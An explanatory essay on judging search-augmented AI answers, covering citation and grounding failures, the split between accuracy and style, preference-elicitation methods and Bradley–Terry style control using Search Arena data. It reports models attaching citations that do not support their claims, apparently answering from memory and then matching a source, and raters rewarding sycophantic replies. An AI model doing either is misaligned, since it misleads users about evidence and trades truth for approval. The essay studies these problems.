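# Style preferences and factual accuracy in search-augmented answers, and how to evaluate both

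## What a search-augmented answer is and what can be judged in it

A search-augmented answer is text that a language model writes after searching the web, usually with citations to the pages it retrieved. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce these answers when they search. A classic search engine returns a ranked list of about ten pages for the user to read, while a search-augmented system returns a few paragraphs, often based on pages the user would never have reached. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five such systems with ordinary Google results. On average, 53% of the web domains used in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query. When the team repeated questions that called for a verdict of yes, no or neither five minutes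 later, up to 27% of the verdicts changed.

A person judging a search-augmented answer sees its text and some links, but usually can't see how the system got from the linked sources to the text. Many of the possible errors in the answer arise during that process.

### From question to cited answer

Google describes the process for developers who build on its Gemini models. The model decides from the prompt whether a search would help. If so, it writes one or more queries, runs them, processes the results and composes a response. Each citation links a passage of the response to a web address. In Google's example, about the final of the 2024 European football championship, the sentence with the score links to Al Jazeera and the next sentence to UEFA. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a similar process for Claude, which can search many times within one request. In newer versions, the model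 also writes code to filter the results before reading them.

The first possible failure is that the model does not search. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. It correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. But when asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, then a trending query, it said he was alive.

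If the model searches, its answer depends partly on its queries. Google may split one question into several related searches, which its guide *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out". A query that drops a condition from the question brings back the wrong pages. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) sorted the wrong answers of four models by cause. On questions about settled facts, badly worded queries caused half or more of the failures, poor sources caused most of the rest, and misuse of good evidence caused 11 to 17%. The order of these causes is more reliable than the percentages. The paper reports a sample of 150 wrong answers per model, but at its reported accuracy GPT-5 got only about 73 of the 783 questions wrong.

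The model then has to pick pages to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five failed runs by hand, and in three of them no page with the answer appeared among the results. It also describes a run where three of the four useful pages did appear, but the model opened a list of the world's largest mosques instead and answered "Faisal Mosque" when the right answer was Taj-ul-Masajid. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a scheme for classifying such errors, has a category for a related fault, in which the model relies on a title or snippet without opening the original.

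Even when a model retrieves the right page, it can misread it or attach the wrong link to a correct sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the second error in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite, and pasted them into other documents. For example, they added the name "Carl Weathers", the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to a page about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked the question again, the model cited the Nixon page for the casting of *Rocky*. In cases where the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered page 12% of the time when the page was random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had earlier marked as relevant but not cited. They tested only one model, which is no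 longer recent, but the pattern suggests that it sometimes wrote the answer from memory and then matched words to find a source.

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much each stage contributes to wrong answers by putting 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services to ten models. For every wrong answer, they turned search off, gave the model the correct government page and asked again. If the answer was still wrong, they attributed the failure to comprehension, which accounted for under 5% of each model's failures. Otherwise they checked the search log. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of failures and had searched without retrieving the right page in 37.6%. The second figure is probably somewhat high, because a run counts as a retrieval failure if it missed the one page the question came from, even if another page held the same fact.

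Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, give reason to doubt that models handle pages well once they have them. They compared 761,495 citations from ten models with the pages behind them and found that 30.6% of the citing sentences distorted their source or had no basis in it. This does not contradict the result from Liu and colleagues, who checked whether the answer was right, not whether its sentences matched their links. A model can be right from memory while its link leads to a page that does not contain the claim.

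### Accuracy, grounding and style

Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true. Grounding is whether the retrieved or cited pages support those claims. Style is how the answer presents them: its length, order, layout, tone and wording, and the way it displays citations. (Wallat and colleagues add a further property, whether the cited page actually caused the model to make the claim. No reader can see that in the answer.)

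A user might ask, "When and why did Pluto lose its planet status?" On 24 August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), meeting in Prague, adopted a definition of a planet with three conditions. According to the IAU (2006), a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto does not meet the third condition. A further resolution passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, and made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects.

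Many web pages could mislead a model on this question. Eight days before the vote, the IAU (2006) published a draft definition with only two conditions, under which the Solar System would have twelve planets and "Pluto remains a planet". *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (Pearson, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told Congress he wants Pluto reinstated. The astronomer Mike Brown, who discovered one of the bodies that prompted the 2006 vote, replied on its twentieth anniversary in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* (Brown, 2026), arguing that a reversal would be based more on nostalgia than on science. People dispute whether the IAU chose well, but the date of its vote and the grounds for it are on record.

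Here are four answers a system might give.

| Answer | Accurate? | Grounded? | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences with the date and the orbit-clearing condition, linked to the release on the final vote | Yes | Yes | Good |
| The same two sentences, linked to the draft of 16 August | Yes | No | Good |
| A heading, three crisp bullets and five links, with the claim that Pluto fell below a new minimum size | No | No | Good |
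| The correct date and reason, properly cited, in the sixth paragraph of 900 words that begin with the Greek for "wanderer" | Yes | Yes | Poor |

The answer with the misplaced link would pass a fact-check. The link would also look right at a glance, because it leads to an official IAU release from the right month. Only someone who opens the page will notice that it omits the orbit-clearing condition.

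The minimum-size answer is the dangerous one, and a model could easily arrive at it. The draft release gives 800 km as the diameter above which gravity normally pulls a body into a ball. A model that mistook this figure for a cut-off for planets would support a false claim with a real number and a link to an official source. Pluto is round enough under the adopted definition, and its size was not the reason it lost its status as a planet.

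A fifth answer, "Pluto remains a planet", links to the draft. The page supports this sentence, but it is false. Wallat and colleagues note that an answer can be wrong despite proper citations, since the cited document may itself be wrong. Here the document is merely out of date, which is harder to spot.

### Features that are hard to place

Some features that look like style may be part of the content. An evaluator can test a feature by changing only that feature and asking whether a careful reader would now believe something different, or believe it more or less firmly. If so, the feature is content and the evaluator should check it against the evidence; otherwise, it is style.

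Hedging affects a claim's accuracy as well as its style. Changing "Astronomers may restore Pluto's status" to "Astronomers will restore Pluto's status" turns a possibility into a prediction that nobody has grounds for. Too much hedging is also an error, since saying that the IAU "perhaps" voted in 2006 casts doubt on a documented fact. Researchers can measure how far a model departs from the right amount of hedging. Among claims it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% should be true. Kale asked four models to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. With search on, all four became more accurate, but their confidence matched their actual success rate less closely. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap between the two rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Kale reads this as overconfidence, but a model that is right 85% of the time can overstate its success by at most 15 points, so overconfidence cannot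 be the whole explanation.

An answer can also mislead by omission, which is harder to catch. The sentence "In August 2006 the IAU published a definition of a planet that includes Pluto" is true, and the draft release supports it. If the answer omits that the IAU adopted a definition excluding Pluto eight days later, the reader comes to believe the opposite of the truth. Seo and colleagues' five-level scale treats a claim that has lost a critical condition as a distortion of its source. But their method compares one sentence with one page, and the Pluto sentence does well on that comparison. To find the omission, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Many omissions are harmless, though, such as leaving out the Greek origin of the word "planet" when explaining Pluto's status.

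The order of information in an answer is mostly style, because a careful reader learns the same thing whether it appears in the first line or the sixth paragraph. Order is part of the content when it implies something, for example that one event led to another.

The number of citations is hard to classify as style or evidence. Four extra links to news stories that all repeat the same IAU release give a careful reader no new reason to believe the answer, while four independent sources would. The count by itself is therefore style, and it is a poor guide to what the links lead to, which is what matters. In the data of Seo and colleagues, answers with more citations distorted their sources less often (28%, down from 35%) but drew more often on unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question (31%, up from 22%).

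The test depends on a careful reader, but Seo and colleagues note that users rarely check the cited pages. A row of links may well make these users more confident in an answer than the links justify. This is a reason to ask separately whether a feature gives readers grounds to believe an answer and whether it makes them believe it regardless.

### Why one score will not do

An accuracy score works best for questions with one short answer, but even there it can fail to distinguish between systems. When Kirsten and colleagues tested five systems on capital cities, four scored 100%, and Google's AI Overviews made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. The ideal response to such a question may be just the city's name, which leaves little else to compare.

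But most people want more than a single fact. Factual lookups make up only about a fifth of the prompts in *Search Arena* (2025), a large collection of real conversations with search-augmented systems. The queries that Kirsten and colleagues used include "how do i stop procrastinating" and "crocs worth it", which have no answer key. The Pluto question asks for both a date and a reason, so an answer that gives only the date is accurate but incomplete. The 900-word answer is fully accurate, but many people would stop reading before they reached the reason.

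A preference score has the opposite weakness, because it can only reflect what the person choosing has noticed. Someone who does not already know why Pluto lost its status must choose between the short correct answer and the minimum-size one mostly by layout and links. If two answers differ only in where a link leads, the choice is nearly random unless the person clicks it.

A **pairwise vote** is a person's choice between two answers to the same question. Votes are easy to collect because nobody has to define quality first, but they don't record the voter's reasons. *Search Arena* notes that the number, relevance and credibility of citations can shape preferences, as can the response's presentation, so any of these may have contributed to a win.

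An **LLM judge** is a language model that researchers prompt to grade or compare answers. It makes large evaluations affordable. Seo and colleagues, for example, used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, for all their classifications. They first compared it with the majority view of three human annotators on 200 samples for each task, and found agreement of 0.79 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge's input limits what it can assess, and it cannot check grounding without the text of the cited pages.

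A **reward model** is trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. Developers then train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train on people's choices directly, as *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) does with judgments about which of two sentences more needs a citation. With either method, the preferences shape the model's answers. If voters tend to pick five links and crisp bullets over the right reason for Pluto's demotion, training will push the model toward links and bullets too.

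## How to find out which style people prefer

**Elicitation** is any procedure for getting people to reveal their preferences. To learn which style people prefer, an evaluator can collect votes, hire raters, run a survey, study how users edit answers, or show people several versions of the same answer. These methods can give different results even for the same person, and some separate preferences about style from other influences much better than others.

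### Votes from the person who asked

In the simplest procedure, a person asks their own question, reads two or more answers without knowing which system wrote which, and picks one. *Search Arena* consists of votes like these. For a similar experiment with more measurements, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated language models for a study two years earlier. Each person wrote a prompt, chose the best of four models' replies, and chatted with all four for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay per week for each. The models were ordinary chatbots rather than search systems, but votes on search-augmented answers have the same problems.

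The strength of this method is that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from it. It is also fairly cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for a session that averaged 52 minutes, or a little over £10 each.

Votes can't separate style from the other qualities of a reply. One of the four models was a standard Llama model. The second was the same model trained on the pooled preferences from the earlier study, and the third had also learned from each participant's own ratings. The fourth got a description of the participant in its instructions. On the first reply, people chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the standard one 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. The preferred models also tended to write longer replies. The two trained models averaged 355 characters, the standard model 306 and the one with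 the description 262. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of winning by 1.57, enough to turn an even choice between two replies into a 61–39 one. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the pooled model's lead over the standard one shrank sharply. But longer replies may also have contained more useful detail, and the votes don't show how much of the extra text was padding.

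People are also inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same trial. The two rankings had the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials.

Behaviour, such as which model a person replies to first or how much they write to it, is a weak substitute for votes. In *PRISM-X*, these signals matched the favourite from people's explicit judgements in only about 30 to 39% of cases, while random picks from four models would match 25% of the time. Behaviour is hard to interpret, since a long conversation can mean that the user enjoyed it or that the first answer left something out.

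### Hired raters with written guidelines

Companies that train models often pay people to compare answers to other people's questions, following written rules. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset collected this way, which Nvidia commissioned from the data vendor Scale AI. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and wrote their reasons. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie.

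The guidelines ranked four priorities: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Raters had to search the internet when unsure of a fact. They could call an answer "slightly better" only if both answers were equal on instructions and correctness. If everything else was equal, they had to prefer the shorter one.

The main advantage of this method is that raters who look things up can catch errors that the person who asked would miss. However, the guidelines settle many questions of style. If raters prefer well-formatted answers after reading that "responses with better formatting are preferred", their preference shows that they followed the guidelines and isn't evidence about what the public likes.

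Even with detailed rules, the raters often disagreed. Before filtering, their agreement was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropping pairs where even those three were far apart, and excluding the 22% of pairs that averaged out to no preference. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model, which learns better from clear cases. But it removes some of the most interesting data for studying style, because tastes may vary on the pairs where people split or see little difference.

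The ban on ties was meant to make raters compare responses more carefully, but it may also have forced people with no preference to choose on some other basis. Raters favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the gap was especially large among "slightly better" verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, but note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have ruled out the latter explanation.

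The raters' written reasons may understate the influence of style, because the raters knew which reasons their employer wanted to hear and people don't always know what swayed them. When a language model classified the reasons, 61.4% discussed correctness, 23.6% length, and only 5.9% qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept raters focused on substance, and they may be right.

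### Asking people what they want

A survey can ask about style directly, without showing any answers. In 2023, participants in the study that preceded *PRISM-X* described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their own descriptions again in 2025, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Fewer than half edited it, and those who did changed 121 characters on average. Preferences seemed stable even though the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period, but showing people their old description probably encouraged them to agree with it. When the team sorted the preferences into 20 groups, only the wish for personalised guidance had grown significantly, from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

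Surveys can also reveal preferences that votes on answers would not show. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people in the United States about ChatGPT and Google. Among those who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often, the most popular aspect of ChatGPT's design was its lack of ads.

The same survey asked whether people would accept errors in exchange for a more pleasant tool. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with three statements that they would prefer ChatGPT for information search "even if it sometimes provides incorrect or misleading information". The statements differed only in the reason for this preference.

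| Reason for preferring ChatGPT | Daily users of both tools (113 people) | Daily users of Google only (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier and more convenient | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| More human-like and personal | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Conversational | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that users may be willing to trade factual accuracy for a better experience, but the data support a weaker claim. Each statement combines a preference, a reason for it and an admission of errors, so a person who agrees may be agreeing mainly with the preference. "Sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in a thousand. All three statements favour ChatGPT, and none describes preferring Google despite its faults. People who use both tools every day may expect to catch errors by checking with Google, as Yazan and colleagues suggest. A better question would put numbers on the trade, for example by asking people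 to choose between a ten-second answer that is wrong once in 20 times and a one-minute answer that is wrong once in 100.

Surveys are cheap, but what people say they want can differ from what they choose. Several of the 20 groups of wishes in *PRISM-X* concern truth, honesty or good sources, and none is a wish for flattery. Yet when the same people rated conversations, they gave higher ratings to models that were more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed excessively and gave unearned praise. A language model scored sycophancy from 1 to 10, and each additional point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, at equal length.

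I would treat surveys as better evidence of what people value, and votes as better evidence of how they react to an answer on the screen. Economists often trust revealed preferences (here, votes) more than stated ones (survey answers) because choices have consequences. But a vote has no consequences for the voter, who often can't tell whether an answer is true. Someone who says they want accuracy and then votes for a flattering answer may have had no way to see that it was less accurate.

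### Inferring style from edits

When users edit a draft to suit themselves, their changes show what they dislike about it in more detail than a vote can. A system can compare the draft with the edited version, infer a rule such as "use shorter sentences", and apply it next time. This approach goes back to a 2024 framework called PRELUDE, which evaluates a system by how much its users still have to edit.

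Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried a simplified version with real people. Each participant revised ten summaries of Wikipedia articles for an assigned audience, either children watching television or busy managers. For some participants, GPT-4o wrote each new summary without access to their earlier edits. For others, it either received their last five edits as examples or kept a running list of the preferences it inferred.

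Giving the model earlier edits as examples brought no significant improvement. With the running list, the summaries needed less editing over time, but Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method because all eight people in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, with little or no rewording. The inferred rules were also shallow. In one case the model correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but it recorded no lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

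Edits are a misleading sign of style preference mainly because editing takes effort. A person who sees a finished draft tends to accept its style and fix only what bothers them most, so an untouched draft may be excellent, or the reader may have been too tired to change it. In Gröner and Chiou's study, the amount of editing correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with how appropriate people had rated the summary beforehand. Of the 64 people who finished, they also had to exclude 18 for rushing and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, although some of those 16 may have been satisfied with it. Less strict exclusions led to similar conclusions. Edits to search-augmented answers are even harder to interpret, because one edit may both correct a fact and change the style.

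### Comparing versions with the same content

A **content-matched pair** is two answers that make the same claims and differ only in presentation. If people prefer one of them, it must be because of its style. For the Pluto question, one version could give the date and the orbit-clearing condition in two sentences, and the other in two bullets with the same links.

Keeping the content the same is difficult because language models often change it when they rewrite. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adapt fact-checking explanations to a reader's profile without altering the facts. Three models, two of which had also written rewrites, then judged by majority vote whether each rewrite was faithful to the evidence. They judged 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites faithful, compared with 83.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 74.0% of those by the small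 model Qwen3.5-4B.

Wen and colleagues built their own set of versions by having a model explain each verdict in four styles. The direct style puts the verdict first with the least support it needs, the evidence-led style takes the evidence piece by piece, the reasoning-led style explains how the findings lead to the conclusion, and the plain-language style uses simple words. A second model checked each version for unsupported claims and overstatement. It also checked, without seeing the labels, that the four styles were recognisably different. Versions that failed were revised up to twice, and the team dropped a claim unless all four versions passed.

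This procedure is worth copying if two problems are fixed. Language models playing the part of people chose among the versions, so their choices don't show what real readers like. The instructions also allowed evidence and length to differ between styles, so a preference for the direct style could simply be a preference for short answers.

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) asked human raters to compare answers presented as plain text, as markdown (text with headings, lists and tables), and as interactive web pages that a model had built for the question. Two raters judged each comparison and could choose "neutral". On 100 mostly information-seeking prompts, such as "History of tea" and "is 897 prime?", raters preferred markdown to plain text in 84.0% of judgements and plain text in 13.5%. On a sample of prompts from the voting site LMArena, they preferred markdown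 81.1% of the time.

These very large margins are strong evidence that people like some formatting, but they may overstate its effect. Leviathan and colleagues don't report checking that the versions made the same claims, and text written to accompany a table may read badly without it. The raters also saw finished results, so their judgements didn't reflect waiting time. This matters most for the interactive pages, which beat markdown in 90.5% of judgements on the information-seeking prompts but could take a minute or two to generate.

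An evaluator can also keep the style feature fixed and vary the content it applies to. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* sampled 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged with some problem, such as vague wording or an unsourced medical claim. It paired sentences from different categories, and 402 people chose which sentence in each pair should get a citation. Removing pairs with broken text left 2,596 judgements. People chose medical sentences over those from each of the seven other categories 57 to 76% of the time. With only about 93 judgements for each pair of categories, the margin of error is roughly ten points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

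Eleven language models chose between the same pairs of sentences. They agreed with people between 50.0% of the time, which is chance, and 62.7%. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, while Mistral Small chose them 48.0% of the time. Llama 70B chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people, perhaps because its training data contained so many of these tags. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree, and 62.7% may be close to the best a model could do.

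The researchers then trained five models on about half of the choices and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% relative to each model's starting level. Llama 1B gained the most, 11.8%, rising from about chance to about 56% agreement. Llama 3B and Mistral Large gained more than 9%. Mistral Small and Llama 70B got slightly worse, but the declines were well within what chance could produce on a test of 1,288 pairs. Labels like these can teach some models where people want citations.

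### Whose preferences the result describes

A 55% win rate for bullets could mean that nearly everyone likes them slightly more, or that 55% of people always want them and 45% never do. In the first case a system should use bullets for everyone, and in the second it should probably offer a choice. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if each person judges several pairs of answers that differ in the same feature.

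*PRISM-X* suggests that shared taste matters more than individual taste, at least for general chat. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on pooled preferences 4.33 points higher than the standard one. Training on each person's own ratings added only another 1.46 points. Kirk and colleagues caution that people may have returned to the same topics as before, so the pooled model could have learned what suited them from the topic alone. Each person also supplied limited data, and a model with more might learn more about their taste.

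An average also depends on who takes part. Of the 530 people in *PRISM-X*, 42% were born in Britain or the United States and only 14 people were born in Asia. Yazan and colleagues recruited only Americans who had already used both tools, and nearly two thirds of their final sample used both every day. Both teams found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and these people may read more patiently than someone searching on a phone. An evaluator who wants to know what a product's users prefer should recruit from those users, or at least report results separately for groups that might differ.

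### When simulated users can stand in for people

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers ask a language model to simulate the user. Two of the studies above ran the same experiment with people and with GPT-4o, and the results show where the simulation works.

Simulation did best at ranking whole systems. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it hold its own conversations with the four models, and its overall ranking matched the human one. When it judged transcripts of the real conversations, it swapped the top two models, which people had rated almost equally. This is modest evidence because there were only four models.

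GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. Even when given the person's own conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32.3% of the time. The order of presentation also affected its choices much more than people's. In those simulated conversations, the model listed first came top in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%, while for people each position came top between 23% and 29% of the time.

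In the editing experiment, simulated users and people led to opposite conclusions. Gröner and Chiou found that GPT-4o, playing the user, needed to edit much less after the system had seen one example of its edits. When people did the editing, the researchers concluded that inferring preferences brought no benefit worth the extra computation. The simulated users had stronger and more consistent styles than people, which made their preferences easier to infer, and they never got tired. The summaries for children that simulated users edited averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), against 88 for those edited by people.

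GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better, but they are still sensitive to order. In a small test by Wen and colleagues, the newer Qwen3.8-27B made the same choice after a change of order only 58.9% of the time. Requiring the same choice in at least three of four orders raised this to 71.0%, but left no usable choice in almost a quarter of cases.

Simulated users are therefore useful for piloting. They can expose confusing instructions and help researchers drop versions that lose badly. Gröner and Chiou cut their human task from 20 summaries to ten after the simulated results levelled off early. Simulated users should not replace people when the differences are small, when individual taste matters, or when effort and patience affect the result. Studies of search need additional care because many people search for recent news. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* drifted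 towards timeless debates such as remote work, whereas people also raised news from after GPT-4o's training data ended.

### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose that people choose bullets over a paragraph 55% of the time, and an evaluator wants to distinguish this from an even split. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding the real one (its power). The number of votes needed is

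n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single vote varies under each win rate, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Ties don't help separate the two versions, so they add to the total.

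| True win rate | Votes needed without ties | Votes needed if 20% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 240 |
| 55% | 780 | 980 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,100 |

At two minutes per vote and the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, 780 votes would cost about £310 in pay.

If a fifth of votes are random because voters are careless, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%, and the evaluator needs about 300 votes instead of 190. Repeated votes from the same person also give less information than votes from different people. If each person votes ten times and those ten votes have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 1,490 from 149 people for a true win rate of 55%.

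### A short protocol

1. **Fix the content.** Write one correct answer, list its claims and citations, and produce the second version from it. Have someone check both versions against the list, including the hedges, and discard the pair if anything has changed.
2. **Vary one style feature.** If the second version has bullets and is also 40% shorter, a win for it can't be credited to either change. Use many different questions, because people may want bullets for a comparison of phones and a single sentence for a date.
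3. **Randomise the order.** Each version should appear first, or on the left, about half the time. Record the position with every vote so that its effect can be measured.
4. **Allow ties.** Report the share of ties alongside the wins, since a 60–40 split means much less if most people saw no difference.
5. **Ask about style and correctness separately.** First ask which version the person would rather read, then which one is more likely to be correct, with "no difference" as an option both times. The claims are identical, so any consistent lead on the second question shows that the style made people more confident without giving them a reason to be.

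## Estimating the pull of length and citations from pairwise votes

Content-matched pairs isolate style, but someone has to write them and pay people to judge them. Public voting sites already have hundreds of thousands of votes on ordinary answers, which differ in length, citations and content all at once. A statistical model can estimate how strongly each difference is associated with winning. These estimates cost little and come from real questions, but they are hard to interpret.

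### The Bradley–Terry model

The **Bradley–Terry model** turns pairwise votes into scores. It assumes that each system has a strength s, a positive number, and that system A beats system B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). If A is three times as strong as B, it wins 75% of their contests. The odds of a win are A's chance of winning divided by B's, which comes to s_A / s_B. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. Writing β for the logarithm of s,

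log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so leaderboards can shift and rescale them to look like chess ratings. On this Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. In the *Search Arena* data, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,151 and GPT-4o mini 973, both with search turned on, so Gemini's predicted share of the votes between them is about 74%.

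The formula has no place for ties, so *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, counts each tie as half a win for each side. Small gaps between scores are also unreliable. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. Removing a very small fraction of the votes in two popular datasets was enough to change the order of the top models.

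### Adding style to the model

**Style control** adds features of the answers to this equation. It became widely known through LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that started Chatbot Arena, the voting site later called LMArena and now Arena. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS suspected length and formatting, and fitted

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

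Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The β scores then compare the systems as if their answers had been alike on those features.

For length, LMSYS divided the difference in the two answers' token counts by their combined total and normalised the result. The division makes the measure relative, so a 20-token difference counts for more between short answers. The ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

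When LMSYS included length, headers, bold text and lists in the equation, length had a coefficient of 0.249 and none of the others exceeded 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the higher coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length. Any feature's coefficient can similarly include the effect of something the equation omits.

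The adjustment lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

A coefficient is easier to interpret as a win rate. *Search Arena* reports a coefficient of 0.334 for length. If two equally strong systems give answers that differ only in length, by one unit, the longer answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.334), or 58%.

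The *Search Arena* paper follows the LMSYS method and doesn't define the unit beyond saying that the differences are "normalized". This probably means that the researchers divided the ratio by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, so that they could compare features. One unit would then be a typical gap in relative length. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer would have almost twice as many tokens as the other. If they used the raw ratio instead, one unit would be the gap between an answer and an empty one, and doubling the length would raise the win rate only to 53%. The 58% is therefore a sensible reading, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding a given number of words.

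### What visitors to Search Arena preferred

*Search Arena* applied style control to answers with citations. It collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Of the prompts, 58% were in English. The systems came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and users could vote for one of two answers, a tie or "both are bad".

*Search Arena* used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts by purpose. Factual lookups made up 19.3% of them, and requests to synthesise information 18.6%. Analysis, recommendations, explanations, creative writing and guidance each accounted for 9 to 11%, and text processing for 3.1%.

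This table gives the main coefficients, with the win rate that each implies between otherwise equal answers.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |
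| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

Length affected votes less than half as much for factual lookups as it did overall, which makes sense because someone looking up a date gains little from a longer answer. The number of citations mattered most for analysis requests and had no significant effect for guidance requests, such as help with debugging.

The type of source had smaller effects. With the number of citations held constant, answers did slightly better if they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and community forums (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). After reading some of the losing answers, the team suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for news questions. These effects may not be robust. In its first analysis, of about 7,000 votes, *Search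 Arena* found that citing forums and YouTube helped when the equation contained only source types, but the effects of source type were no longer significant once the equation also included length and the number of citations.

The result for irrelevant citations is the most worrying in the table, but it rests on a much smaller sample. Checking whether a page supports a claim costs money, so the team took about 100 conversations from each of eight prompt categories. They downloaded the cited pages, using official interfaces or video transcripts for sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and excluded samples whose pages they could not get. That left 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages.

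Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims paired with their links and used the linked page to label each pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". Human experts checked some of the labels. The team counted the pairs with each label in every answer and put the three counts into the Bradley–Terry model.

Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect on votes. The team concluded that users do not distinguish between them, and suspects that people respond to the mere presence of citations.

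### Whether the citations win the votes

The team describe their analysis as purely correlational. Three members, King, Miroyan and Wu, were less careful in a post for the general public, writing that "simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win a vote". The votes can't establish that, because nobody assigned citations to answers at random.

Citations are correlated with other things that people may want. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve a lot of material, and 57.6% on the medium setting. The higher setting also produced longer answers with more citations, so voters may have liked the links, the length, or the extra information it retrieved.

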